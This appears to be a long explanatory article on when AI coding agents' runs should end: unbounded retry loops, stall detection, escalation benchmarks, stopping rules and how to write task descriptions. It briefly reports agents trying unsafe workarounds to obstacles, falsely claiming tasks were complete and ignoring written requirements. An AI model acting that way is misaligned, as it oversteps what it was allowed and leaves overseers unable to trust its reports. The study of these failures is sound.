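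An example from a project named LiteRAG shows how easily the software around an agent can keep a run from ending. The program asks a model for a plan and tries to interpret the reply. If the reply has the wrong format, the program discards the error and asks again until it gets a plan it can use, with no limit on attempts, time or tokens.

A loop that retries until the model gets the format right can pass every test before release. If the model gets the format wrong 10% of the time at random, six failures in a row happen once in a million requests. But failures aren't always random, and a request that makes the model use the wrong format every time will keep the program running until someone stops it or the money runs out. An attacker who finds such a request can run up the owner's bill.

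When the model in a virtual assistant published by Nvidia returned an empty answer, the program added the sentence "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and tried again. Each failure made the context longer, so each new attempt used more tokens than the last.

Many programs have a limit, but in the wrong place. Suppose a writing agent may take at most 10 turns per draft, and a reviewing agent returns drafts until it approves one. The writer's count restarts with each draft, so 100 rejected drafts can take 1,000 turns. Only a limit on the number of drafts, or on the whole run, would end the loop.

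Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan to find these faults without running the program. It reads Python code and translates it into a common description of loops, model calls, additions to the context, exits and limits. The translation is necessary because programmers often build agents with ready-made frameworks, in which a loop may appear only as a connection between two components. The tool then draws a graph from this description and searches it for cycles. It keeps a cycle if the agent can reach it and repeating it costs money or enlarges the context. Then it checks whether some limit covers the whole cycle. Finally, GPT-5.5 removes doubtful cases, such as test code.

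The researchers ran it on 6,549 agent projects from GitHub:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Projects scanned | 6,549 |
| Suspicious loops after the code analysis | 340, in 264 projects |
| Reports after GPT-5.5's filtering | 74 |
| Confirmed by the researchers | 68, in 47 projects |

In all six false alarms, the tool failed to recognize an existing limit, for example one set outside the loop. The most common confirmed faults were unlimited retries (17), unlimited tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no maximum number of turns (14).

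The 47 projects are 0.7% of the sample, but the true share is probably higher. When the researchers checked the extra alarms raised by two simpler methods, Codex and direct questions to GPT-5.5, they found seven real faults that IAL-Scan had missed. Nobody searched all the projects by hand, so the total number of missed faults is unknown. The filtering results also vary somewhat between runs. Two repeat runs on the same 264 projects found 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed faults.

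"Confirmed" means that two of the researchers read the code and agreed that nothing effectively limits the loop. It does not mean that anyone saw the loop run forever, and most of these loops probably end after one or two rounds in normal use. The sample is weak evidence about the big commercial agents, because it contains only Python applications built on eight frameworks, while Codex's harness is written in Rust.

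The distinction between an exit and a limit still applies in goal mode. In its advice on long goals, OpenAI writes that Codex stops when "it's confident it has reached the stopping condition". This exit depends on the model's judgment. A token budget on the goal is a limit because it applies whatever the model concludes.

IAL-Scan cannot detect a loop that has a limit but makes no progress. Hou and colleagues exclude such loops because it is impossible to tell from the code alone whether a step brought the task closer to completion. A program limited to 10,000 model calls passes the check even if the last 9,990 repeat a failed search. The overnight goal and Doom666's nine-hour run weren't infinite in this sense either, because the user's allowance limited both, but it stopped them only once it was used up.

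## What makes a run stop at the right time?

A budget is a fixed limit on a run's steps, tokens, time or money. A budget that the harness enforces on the whole run guarantees that the run will end, but the task may still be unfinished. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 46 long command-line tasks, such as repairing a broken data pipeline, with 90 minutes for each. In 79% of the unsuccessful runs, time ran out while the agent was still working. Average scores in those runs ranged from only 10% to 35% of the available points, depending on the model.

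A tighter budget would have ended these failed runs sooner, but it would also have cut off some runs that succeeded. A run therefore needs other ways to stop besides using up its budget.

### Five ways for a run to end

A person returning to a finished run has to respond differently depending on why it ended. The table shows five ways a run can end for the agent that had to repair `add_month`. A done condition is a stated, checkable test of whether the task is complete. Escalation means stopping to ask a person for help and reporting what blocks the work.

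| Exit | Example | What the user should find |
|---|---|---|
| Done condition met | All tests pass | The fix and the test output |
| Budget spent | The agent has used its 80 steps | Partial work, labeled as unfinished |
| No progress | The December test fails in the same way after several repairs | The best version so far and a list of attempts |
| Unrecoverable fault | The sandbox has crashed and will not restart | The last saved files and the error message |
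| Escalation | The agent has no permission to edit `dates.py` | A request for permission and the work so far |

Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, proposes a similar list and adds a "no-op", a clean end for a run that finds nothing to do. Macedo also insists that an error or running out of budget never counts as success. This matters most when another program starts the next job as soon as a run ends, because nobody is there to notice that the first job is unfinished. Of 50 instructions for delegated work in the Loop Library, a public collection, 74% named their possible end states. People who publish such instructions have probably thought about them more than most users, so the share in everyday use is likely lower.

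The harness can enforce a budget by counting, and for many coding tasks a test suite can check whether the task is done. Recognizing that a run has stalled or needs help is harder, because the answer depends on what further work could still achieve.

### Signs that a run has stalled

The simplest sign that an agent is stuck is repetition. Meta's *Wink* treats three or more identical or similar tool calls in a row as a sign of a loop. But an agent waiting for a build has a good reason to repeat the same check, and an agent can also be stuck without repeating itself. When Chen and colleagues studied agents that had permanently lost access to their sandbox, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each made more than 70 further calls on average. Exact repeats of earlier calls made up 79% of these for Kimi but only 6% for Haiku, so a check for exact repeats would work well on Kimi but miss most of Haiku's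 wasted calls.

Unchanged files are another sign, though an agent reading code to find the cause of a bug can make good progress without changing anything. Files can also change without progress, as when the agent in the earlier example built a whole website in the wrong folder.

A recurring error shows that a repair has not worked, but it does not reliably show that the run will fail. *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this sign on 60 recorded runs of Claude Code with Opus 4.8. It reduced each failing output to its first error line and removed numbers and file paths, so that two failures of the same kind would match. An error recurred in nine of the ten failed runs, but also in 36 of the 50 successful ones. Ending every run at its first repeated error would therefore have stopped 45 runs, four fifths of which were going to succeed.

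A run's length alone is also an unreliable sign of failure. On tasks from the plotting library Matplotlib, failed runs took 45 turns on average and successful ones took 20, so an unusually long run suggested failure. On tasks from the documentation tool Sphinx, the averages were 36 and 31, too close for length to help much.

All these signs are easy to check, but each gives too many false alarms to justify ending a run by itself. They are more useful as a reason to look at the run more closely.

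### Redirecting an agent before stopping it

TokenEconomizer, a program that controls an agent from outside, calculates a normal run length for each project by taking the number of turns that 90% of earlier successful runs stayed within and adding 25%. If a run exceeds this length, or if its errors pile up or recur, a language model reads a summary of the last 24 actions and judges whether the agent is stuck.

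If the judge is confident that the agent is stuck in a loop, the program describes the loop to the agent and asks it to try something different. If the pattern returns and the judge agrees again, the program ends the run. As a last resort, the program can end a run at 2.5 times the normal length without consulting the judge, but only if the agent has made many edits, produced at least six error outputs and repeated an earlier error in at least a fifth of its failures.

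In one run, Opus 4.8 had edited the same file 11 times in 18 turns without running a test when the program redirected it. It then ran the tests and finished after 31 turns, compared with 42 without the program. In another run, the program stopped the agent after 25 turns on a task that it also failed without the program, after 32 turns.

The average cost saving was smaller, at 7.1% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.4% with Opus 4.8 when this guard was used alone. Sonnet's success rate rose from 74.7% to 76.2%, while Opus's fell from 74.0% to 72.6%. The complete program cut costs by 18.4% to 30.9% across five pairings of agent and model. In the two pairings where the researchers tested the parts separately, removing unused tools and giving the agent facts about the project saved more than the guard did. The guard also requires a record of which earlier runs succeeded. The benchmark's grader supplied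 this, but a company would need a substitute, such as whether a developer accepted the change.

Wink, which is in everyday use at Meta, also redirects agents. A second model reviews each run at regular intervals while the agent works. If it finds a loop, a series of failed tool calls or a departure from the user's instructions, it inserts a correction into the conversation without showing it to the user. Of about 43,000 sessions recorded before Wink was introduced, 29% had at least one of these problems and 5% contained a loop.

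According to Meta's engineers, agents recovered in 90.9% of 5,194 sessions that received one correction and in 79.1% of 5,360 that received several. These rates make the corrections look more effective than they were. An agent counted as recovered if a model reviewing the next 15 steps found clear progress and no return of the problem, even if the agent didn't complete the task. Sessions with one correction were also easier, since a persistent problem usually leads to a second. Some agents would have recovered without a correction, and the engineers noticed cases where it arrived after the agent had already fixed the problem.

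A comparison with uncorrected sessions is more informative. For 15 days, Meta switched Wink on for half of its traffic. Token use per session fell by 5.3%, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. In a separate comparison, the share of reviews that found a problem was 15.1% with corrections and 18.6% without them. These improvements are modest, but the effect on troubled sessions was presumably larger, because most sessions had no problem to correct.

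Both systems mainly prompt the agent to try a different approach, which helps only if a different approach could work. If the agent needs a permission that only a person can grant, trying another approach just prolongs the run.

### ImpasseBench: agents that need outside help

Chen and colleagues built ImpasseBench (October 2026) to measure what agents do in that situation. They started with 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python projects and injected one of twelve faults into the environment:

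| Kind of fault | Faults | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent barrier | Read-only file system; no space to write; unreadable source code; write-protected source code; missing software package; sandbox lost early | Ask for help |
| Limit on testing | Unreadable tests; damaged Python installation; sandbox lost after an edit | Save the fix and report it as untested |
| Temporary fault | Git fails once; sandbox fails twice | Try again |
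| Nothing to repair | The bug is already absent | Report this and change nothing |

To succeed, an agent has to handle temporary faults without asking for help, but ask when a barrier is persistent. Each run was limited to 80 steps, which was enough for 98.5% of runs with no fault or only a temporary one.

For the faults that don't clear on their own, the researchers defined in advance what an agent must observe before it has enough evidence of the problem. If the source code is write-protected, for example, the agent must have an edit refused and must also either look up who owns the file or try and fail to change its permissions. If a package is missing, the agent must try and fail both to import it and to install it. A program then found the step at which each run met the definition. Meeting it doesn't prove that no solution exists, so a few more checks after that step are reasonable.

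Eight models attempted the tasks with two sets of tools, for a total of 19,371 runs. The basic set already allowed an honest ending, because the agent could submit its work and mark it as unverified. The second set added an escalation tool, which ends the run and files a report for a person. These are the results for the persistent barriers, in pairs of runs where the agent had sufficient evidence both with and without the tool:

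| | Without the escalation tool | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Average step at which evidence was sufficient | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Average number of further calls | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Ended by the agent within ten steps of that point | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Exhausted the budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |

Agents found the evidence in nearly every run (98.6% of runs without the tool), so their difficulty was acting on it. The tool came with an instruction to use it for persistent problems the agent could not solve, so the experiment can't separate the tool's effect from the instruction's. Either way, the change is easy to copy because it requires no new model.

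Some agents also tried unsafe ways around the obstacle, in 3.9% of runs without the tool and 0.7% of runs with it. In every case, they already had sufficient evidence when they tried.

The tool made little difference when asking for help was the wrong response. When the bug was already absent, agents reported this and left the code alone in only 10.7% of runs without the tool and 11.5% with it. Stopping without changing anything, as Macedo recommends, seems to be one of the hardest ways for an agent to end a run.

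### Differences between models, and requests that came too soon

The averages combine very different models. This table again covers only the persistent barriers. The last column gives the share of reports with enough information for a person to act on.

| Model | Reached the limit without the tool | Reached the limit with the tool | Runs with a report | Sufficient reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
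| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 90.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 0% | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% | 59.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% | 0% | 19.7% | 86.9% |

Skill at repairing code does not explain these differences. Gemini 3.1 Pro repaired 67.6% of the tasks that had no fault, yet it used up its budget in two fifths of the blocked runs. Qwen3-Coder 30B repaired only 43.1% but almost never used up its budget, because it usually submitted its work as unverified instead of asking for help. All eight models predate the GPT-6 family, so the results are weak evidence of how the newest agents behave.

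The tool also caused some agents to give up too soon. When the sandbox failed twice and then recovered, GPT-5.6 Terra asked for help in nine of its 102 runs without having changed any code, and Kimi did so in one run. All ten runs failed, although the agent could still have completed the task. Terra's success rate across both temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, but a drop this size could be due to chance.

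The tool greatly improved blocked runs, but it saved Terra only about nine calls in each, because Terra had not been wasting its whole budget without it. It also made Terra fail some tasks that another attempt would have completed. Whether the tool is worthwhile for Terra depends on how often faults are temporary. After two connection errors, the agent cannot tell whether the fault is temporary or permanent, so a harness could require a third attempt, perhaps after a pause, before it accepts a request for help.

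### A reminder from the harness

Because Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the escalation tool, Chen and colleagues tested whether the harness could prompt the model to use it. They added a rule-based monitor that checks only the output of the agent's own tools. When the errors and failed repairs match a pattern, such as a refused edit followed by a refused change of permissions, the monitor reminds the agent to review what it can still do and offers it a partly completed report. The agent can ignore both.

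The researchers tested this on 102 SWE-bench Verified tasks that they had not used when designing the rules. In this experiment, when a request for help was accepted, a script removed the obstacle and the agent could continue with its remaining steps.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked runs in which the agent asked for help | 16.3% | 42.5% |
| Blocked runs that ended in a successful repair | 7.6% | 21.8% |
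| Success on tasks with no fault | 50.3% | 49.0% |

Both columns show about one repair for every two requests for help, which is close to the model's success rate on tasks with no fault. The monitor therefore seems to have helped simply by getting more agents to ask. More than half of the blocked runs still ended without a request for help.

The script also answered every accepted request immediately. A person may take hours, especially at night, so a real run would have to pause until the reply arrives, which some harnesses handle badly. The monitor's rules presumably work best on the kinds of fault the researchers had in mind.

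### What the reports left out

A request for help is useful only if the reader can act on it. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rate 3,149 of the reports without knowing which model had written each one. It judged 74.1% of them sufficient and the rest partly sufficient. (Terra's own reports got the best ratings. They may simply be better, but a model may also prefer its own style.)

Nearly all reports fully described the obstacle, the help needed and the sign that work could resume. But 35.7% left out part of the agent's own progress, such as which changes it had saved or whether it had tested them. Whoever removes the obstacle then has to read through the run to find out what is left to do. The researchers recommend explicitly requesting saved changes, unfinished work and test results on the report form, which seems an easy improvement.

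### Runs that end too early

Agents also stop while they could still make progress. In the long terminal tasks that Li and colleagues studied, 124 of 660 unsuccessful runs, or 19%, ended because the agent stopped on its own. In 14 of these, the agent had earned at least 75% of the points. Seven models stopped on the same legal task with 80% to 87% of the points and about 20 minutes left.

The agents could see only simple checks, while hidden tests decided most of the score, so some of these early stops were reasonable mistakes. When seven models stop at nearly the same place, the task probably contains a requirement that is easy to miss. Other early stops are harder to excuse. Kimi K2.6 had earned only 11% of the points on average when it stopped early.

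Runs end early much more often when agents have more time. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined two benchmarks in which agents submit successive versions of their work and receive a score for each. On AutoLab, which sets research and engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours, agents ended 66% of runs themselves, typically after using 32% of the available time. GPT-5.5 ended 97% of its runs. On FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended before the 20-hour limit.

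Stopping early can be the right choice, since a good result may not be worth improving. To test whether the runs that stopped early had more to gain, the researchers compared each one with other attempts by the same model that had a similar score at that point but kept working. By the deadline, those attempts had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE.

Agents also stop too early outside programming. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents act as patient advocates and have up to 150 actions to complete casework. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 71% ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained. The agent had done some work in 97% of these runs. Of the 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion, 32% were false. A higher action limit could help models such as Inkling, which used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs, but it is unlikely to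 help models that stop before reaching it.

When a model finishes early, Codex's goal mode starts it again in the same conversation. Zheng and colleagues calculated the effect of instead using the remaining time for a fresh attempt and keeping the best result. This would have added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. If the harness had returned the last version rather than the best, starting over would have lowered the scores by about 8 points. A harness should also save earlier versions within a single run, because later edits can destroy a correct fix, as Kim and colleagues (2026, cited by Cim and colleagues) showed.

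These figures come from recorded runs, with other attempts at the same task used in place of restarts. They also require a score for every version, which most office tasks don't have.

### When another hour is worth paying for

A simple calculation can help decide whether to continue a run. Let *V* be the value of the finished result, *c* the cost of another hour and *p* the chance that the run finishes successfully within that hour. Another hour brings *pV* on average and costs *c*, so the run should continue while

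*pV* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*V*.

If the result is worth $400 and each hour of the run costs $30, the run should stop when its chance of finishing in the next hour falls below 30/400, or 7.5%.

| Chance of finishing in the next hour | Expected value | Expected gain after paying $30 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $80 | $50 |
| 10% | $40 | $10 |
| 7.5% | $30 | $0 |
| 5% | $20 | −$10 |
| 1% | $4 | −$26 |

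Money already spent should not affect whether a run continues. A run with a 10% chance of succeeding in the next hour is worth continuing even if it has already cost $300, while one with a 3% chance is not, even if it has cost only $5. The hourly cost should include any harm from the delay as well as the tokens, and the value of the result should be net of the cost of checking it. If checking takes $50 worth of a person's time, a $400 result is worth only $350 and the threshold rises to 8.6%.

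The rule assumes that the chance *p* does not rise later. In that case, if the next hour isn't worth its cost, no later hour will be either, so stopping is right. But suppose that a long test must finish before the agent can make its final repair, so the chance is 5% in the next hour and 50% in the hour after that. Under the rule, the user would stop, although up to two more hours of work would cost $58.50 on average and give a 52.5% chance of a result worth $400, for an expected gain of about $150. In such a case, the user should compare the total cost with the total chance over the whole period.

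Zheng and colleagues derive a more general version for work that can improve gradually. They replace the value of finishing with the expected size of the next improvement, which depends on how far the current result falls below what other runs achieve on the same task. In one example, two runs by the same model had gone a tenth of the budget without improving. The run with 65 points later gained 22.7, while the run with 91 points gained only 1.0. A rule that stops every run after the same period without improvement would treat them alike.

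In the recorded data, a long period without improvement made a new improvement less likely but not smaller. Stopping based on expected gain beat the best simpler rules by 5.9 points on AutoLab and 5.4 on FrontierSWE, while using half the budget on average. Restarting stalled runs did no better than the simpler rules. These results are compatible with ImpasseBench, because nothing outside the agent's control blocked the tasks on these benchmarks, so a stalled run could still recover. A pause in progress is a much better reason to stop when the agent also has evidence of an obstacle it can't remove.

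### Estimating the chance of success

The arithmetic is easy, but it depends on *p*, which agents estimate poorly. The false claims of completion in *BABA-Bench* show that many agents can't tell whether they have finished, let alone how likely they are to finish in the next hour. In the Princeton results described earlier, the most accurate agent's confidence ratings barely distinguished its successes from its failures.

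Agents also don't seem to decide when to stop based on the value of further work. On AutoLab and FrontierSWE, they tended to stop just after submitting a version, whether or not it had raised their score. The final submission was a new best in only 26% of AutoLab runs and 30% of FrontierSWE runs, compared with 47% and 44% for earlier submissions in the same runs. Agents checked the time in only 10% of AutoLab runs, so in most runs they hadn't measured how much was left.

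An outside system can make the estimate instead. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) proposes scoring an unfinished run against criteria drawn from earlier tasks and from other attempts at a similar stage, then continuing only the most promising attempts. However, the monitors described earlier had trouble distinguishing good runs from bad ones early on, so companies need to test such scores on their own work before using them to decide which runs to end.

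A company can also estimate the chance of success from its own records. Suppose 40 earlier runs on similar tasks were still unfinished after two hours, and 2 of them succeeded in the third hour. The estimated chance is 5%, which is below the 7.5% threshold, so the next such run should stop after two hours. But with only 40 runs, the true chance could plausibly be from about 1% to 17%. The company would need records of several hundred such runs to reliably distinguish 5% from 7.5%.

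## What must a task description contain?

The person who writes the request usually defines when the task is done and sets the budget. A vague request does little harm when someone supervises the agent, because that person can correct the agent a minute later. An agent that works alone overnight has only the request, the files it can reach and its own guesses.

OpenAI's *Best practices*, a guide for Codex users, recommends that a request contain the goal, the context (such as relevant files and error messages), the constraints, and the conditions that must hold when the task is done. For unattended work, it also helps to state which assumptions the agent may make, when it should ask, how much it may spend, and what it should report at the end. These additions replace the answers a person would otherwise give during the run. The table applies all eight parts to the repair of `add_month`.

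| Part | Example | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Result wanted | Customers with invoices dated the 31st can open the billing page | Good work on the wrong problem |
| Inputs and where they are | `dates.py`, Monday's error log, the test command | Work on an old copy or in the wrong folder |
| What must not change | Issued invoices, existing tests, the database | Damage to something that worked |
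| Done condition | A new test for January 31 passes, and so do all the old ones | Stopping too early, or endless polishing |
| Permitted assumptions | One month after January 31 is the last day of February | A halt over a trifle, or a guess that nobody notices |
| When to ask | The fix would alter issued invoices | A costly decision made alone, or a workaround for a missing permission |
| Budget | One hour or $10 | A week's allowance gone overnight |
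| Final report | The cause, the changed files, the test output, anything untested | Unfinished work that looks finished |

A budget works reliably only if the harness enforces it, and agents sometimes ignore requirements they have read. But a written requirement at least makes a violation easy to recognize afterwards.

The done condition usually takes the most thought. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* (2026) gives "Implement the plan in this Markdown file" as an example of a weak goal. That goal leaves the agent to judge for itself whether it has followed the plan. In the stronger example, the agent has to port a software library, keep its public interface compatible, pass the library's original tests and document any differences. The agent can run those tests to check its work.

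### "Make the site faster"

This request leaves open which pages matter, for whom, and how fast is fast enough. For an imaginary online shop, a usable version might be:

> Product pages in our shop load too slowly on phones, and customers leave before they see the product photo. Please make the photo appear sooner.
>
> The code is in `shop/`, and the README there explains how to start a test copy. `npm run perf` loads the 20 pages in `perf/pages.txt` on a simulated phone and prints how long each photo takes to appear. Yesterday the median was 4.8 seconds.
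>
> Don't change the text, prices, checkout, web addresses or database. Don't edit the existing tests, the page list or the measuring script.
>
> You are done when three measurements in a row give a median of 2.5 seconds or less with no page above 3.5, all existing tests pass, and `npm run screenshots` finds nothing missing or moved on the 20 pages.
>
> You may compress images and delay loading anything below the first screen. For choices that visitors can't see, pick the simplest option and note it.
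>
> Stop and ask me if the target would require a paid service, a database change or the removal of a feature, or if the measuring script doesn't work.
>
> Stop after three hours or $40, even if you haven't reached the target. Open a pull request but don't merge it. List each page's times before and after, the changed files, what you tried that didn't work and anything you didn't test.

Several of the conditions block ways to reach the target without doing the job. If the target covered only the median, the agent could speed up eleven of the 20 pages and make the other nine slower. Without the screenshots, it could remove half the page. If the shop has no measuring script, writing one is a separate first task, and a person should check its results before an agent tries to improve them.

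### "Sort out the expense reports"

"Sort out" could mean filing the reports, chasing missing receipts, or approving and paying the claims. This version assumes that the user wants to approve them and needs the preparation done:

> Please check the November expense claims so that I can approve them on Tuesday. The 64 claim forms are in `Expenses/2026-11/claims` and the receipts are in `Expenses/2026-11/receipts`. Use the rules in `travel-policy-2026.pdf` and ignore older versions. Make a new spreadsheet, `november-review.xlsx`, with one row per expense and columns for employee, date, amount, category, receipt file and status ("ready" or "query"). Don't edit, move or rename the original files, email anyone, or approve or pay anything. You are done when every expense on the 64 forms has exactly one row, the amounts add up to the total of the forms to the cent, every "ready" row has a receipt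 for the same amount and meets the policy, and every "query" row has a reason. You may accept a receipt dated up to two days before or after the date on the form. If you can't read a receipt, or two people have claimed the same one, mark a query instead of guessing. Stop and ask me if you can't open a folder, if there aren't exactly 64 forms, or if the policy contradicts itself. Stop after two hours and save what you have. Finish with a one-page report that gives the number and total of ready and query rows, the largest queries, any forms you didn't finish and any assumptions you made.

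The "query" status lets the agent finish honestly even if a third of the receipts are missing. If the done condition were "all claims approved", the agent could meet it only by approving doubtful ones. But like any control total, the matching sum won't reveal an expense in the wrong category.

### What missing information costs

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents lose when a request is incomplete. They built 100 tasks from real jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, where each client had paid at least $4,000. A language model with the complete requirements played the client. The agents had instructions to clarify the request before starting, and then worked without further help. These are the shares of tasks that passed every test:

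| Information the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request, no questions | 6% | 5% |
| Incomplete request, questions before starting | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered more than half of the loss, but the models still did much better with complete requirements. GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models, reached 67% by asking questions. The 5% and 6% figures probably understate how useful the software was, because the tests depended on details such as the start command, and a good program with a different one would fail. The simulated client also knew every answer, which real clients often don't.

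Agents do much worse when they have to decide whether to ask for clarification than when the task description is complete. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 solvable tasks and planted three to five gaps in each, such as a missing value or two contradictory rules. An agent could ask a simulated person about the gaps, and had to resolve all of them to pass. With complete information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask for what was missing, it solved 9%. GPT-5.4 fell from 67% to 1%. On database questions, Claude fell from 91% to 39%.

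Many of the gaps became visible only after the work had begun. In the database tasks, Claude asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. Asking questions at the start is therefore useful but not sufficient, and the agent also needs a way to ask while it works.

Agents can also ask too many questions. On the software tasks, about three quarters of Claude's questions concerned none of the planted gaps, although some may have been sensible anyway. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which analyses 700 underspecified software tasks, warns that extra questions can bring in enough irrelevant context to cancel out what the agent learns from them.

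The timing of an answer matters as well. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed one piece of information from each task and supplied it at a fixed point in the run. The table gives their results on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short tool-using tasks, as the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| When the agent got the information | Missing goal | Missing input |
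|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first tenth of a run, while information about inputs stays useful until about halfway. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, because the gain from supplying a missing input had already fallen to three percentage points by 30% of the run. The samples are also small. Still, it seems clear that a user with five minutes to spare should spend them at the start of a run.

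Few agents ask that early. In 300 sessions with a question tool available, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better, but these results are a good reason to write down when the agent should ask.

### When the user doesn't know what is missing

Users can't write down requirements they don't know about. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks for a module that retries the payment. But the request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the reply was lost, so a module built exactly as requested will charge customers twice.

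The researchers built 64 tasks of this kind. Each had five requirements that the agent could discover from the code, the records or its own experiments, and the user's first instruction covered at most two of them. Eight leading models had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the incomplete description than with a complete one; for GPT-5.6 Sol, the drop was 53 points. Letting agents submit up to four times, with a complaint from the simulated user after each failure, did not close the gap, and neither did a plan mode, in which the agent plans before acting.

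Liu and colleagues designed the tasks around such gaps, so a typical request loses less to them. However, they also found that in 100 real coding conversations, 56% of the first instructions left out something the project turned out to need. The agent could have inferred about half of the useful later additions from the project itself.

Agents scored 16 to 34 points higher when told to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needs, not as the complete specification. A user can do something similar by stating the purpose along with the proposed solution. For example, "Customers can't pay when checkout times out; I think we need a retry, but check the payment records first" gives the agent a reason to find the double charge.

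### Instructions that outlast the conversation

Instructions that apply to every task in a project usually go in `AGENTS.md`, which Codex loads automatically, so users don't have to repeat them in each request. OpenAI recommends that the file contain the project's layout, the commands for running and testing it, the team's conventions, any prohibitions and what counts as "done". A project can have several of these files, and the one closest to the folder in use takes precedence. OpenAI advises keeping the file short and adding a rule only after the agent has repeated a mistake.

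A long task also needs a plan that survives compaction. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* (2025) describes one method. `PLANS.md` contains the rules for writing a plan, and `AGENTS.md` directs the agent to follow them for complex work. The agent then writes a plan for the task and keeps it up to date. OpenAI reports that a very similar file let Codex work for more than seven hours from a single prompt.

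A newcomer with no memory of earlier conversations has to be able to continue the work from the plan alone. The plan begins with what the user will be able to do afterwards and how to see it working. It then names the files to change, the commands to run and the output to expect, and explains how to retry or undo risky steps. OpenAI wants acceptance criteria to describe behavior a person can check, such as a web address that returns "OK", because an agent can add code that has the right name but does nothing useful.

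While working, the agent keeps a checklist with times, a list of surprises, and a log of decisions and the reasons for them. After a compaction, the agent can read these notes to see what it has already done, and the user can read them in the morning to see what happened overnight. Agents can keep the same kind of notes for office work. OpenAI's white paper suggests a folder of notes on people, projects and decisions that the user can open and correct.

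Under `PLANS.md`, the agent is supposed to "resolve ambiguities autonomously" and proceed to the next milestone without asking the user. This makes sense for choices that are easy to reverse, since the user can review them later in the decision log. But the log can't reverse a payment or restore a deleted file, so the request should list such actions among the reasons to stop and ask.

### Do instruction files improve results?

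Controlled tests have found that instruction files have little or no effect on agents' success. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, two versions of Codex and Qwen Code on 300 SWE-bench tasks and 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written their own instruction files. Agent-generated files lowered success by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second, and raised costs by 20% and 23%. Developer-written files raised success by 2.4 points and costs by up to 19%. None of these changes in success was distinguishable from chance, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

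The files did affect what the agents did. Agents used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains much of the extra cost. Most of the files contained an overview of the project, but these overviews did not help the agents find the relevant code any sooner.

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested newer models on 17 tasks from three projects, with 288 runs in total. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect, since Khatri calculated that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point improvement. Khatri also read the runs that narrowly failed and found that the agents had mostly made engineering mistakes that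 no fact about the project would have prevented.

The one sign of a practical benefit came from a file warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per task with the file and 3.7 times without it, and runs with the file took about a quarter less time. These results come from five tasks in one project and could be chance, but *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) also reports that median completion time fell by 29% and average output by 20%. These reductions conflict with the higher costs in the larger study, and it isn't clear why.

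These null results apply to files added to descriptions that were already good. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite the requests in their 138 new tasks to include the expected behavior and a precise specification, which left less for a file to add. Both studies also measured success with tests, which would not have shown whether a file kept an agent from breaking a team's unwritten rules. `AGENTS.md` is therefore probably best used for commands, prohibitions and unusual conventions that an agent can't easily discover.

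### What the successful long runs had

Published accounts of very long runs describe far more preparation than writing a good prompt. The 42-hour run in the table is a developer's restructuring of a desktop app, described in *Running a Codex Agent for 42h*. The table's Bun entry refers to a widely used program for running JavaScript, which Sumner's agents translated from the language Zig to Rust.

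| Project | Specification | Tests | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi's design tool, about 25 hours | Goals, exclusions, fixed limits, deliverables and a demonstration to reproduce | Tests and other automatic checks after each milestone | Little during the run; written rules told the agent to repair failures before continuing |
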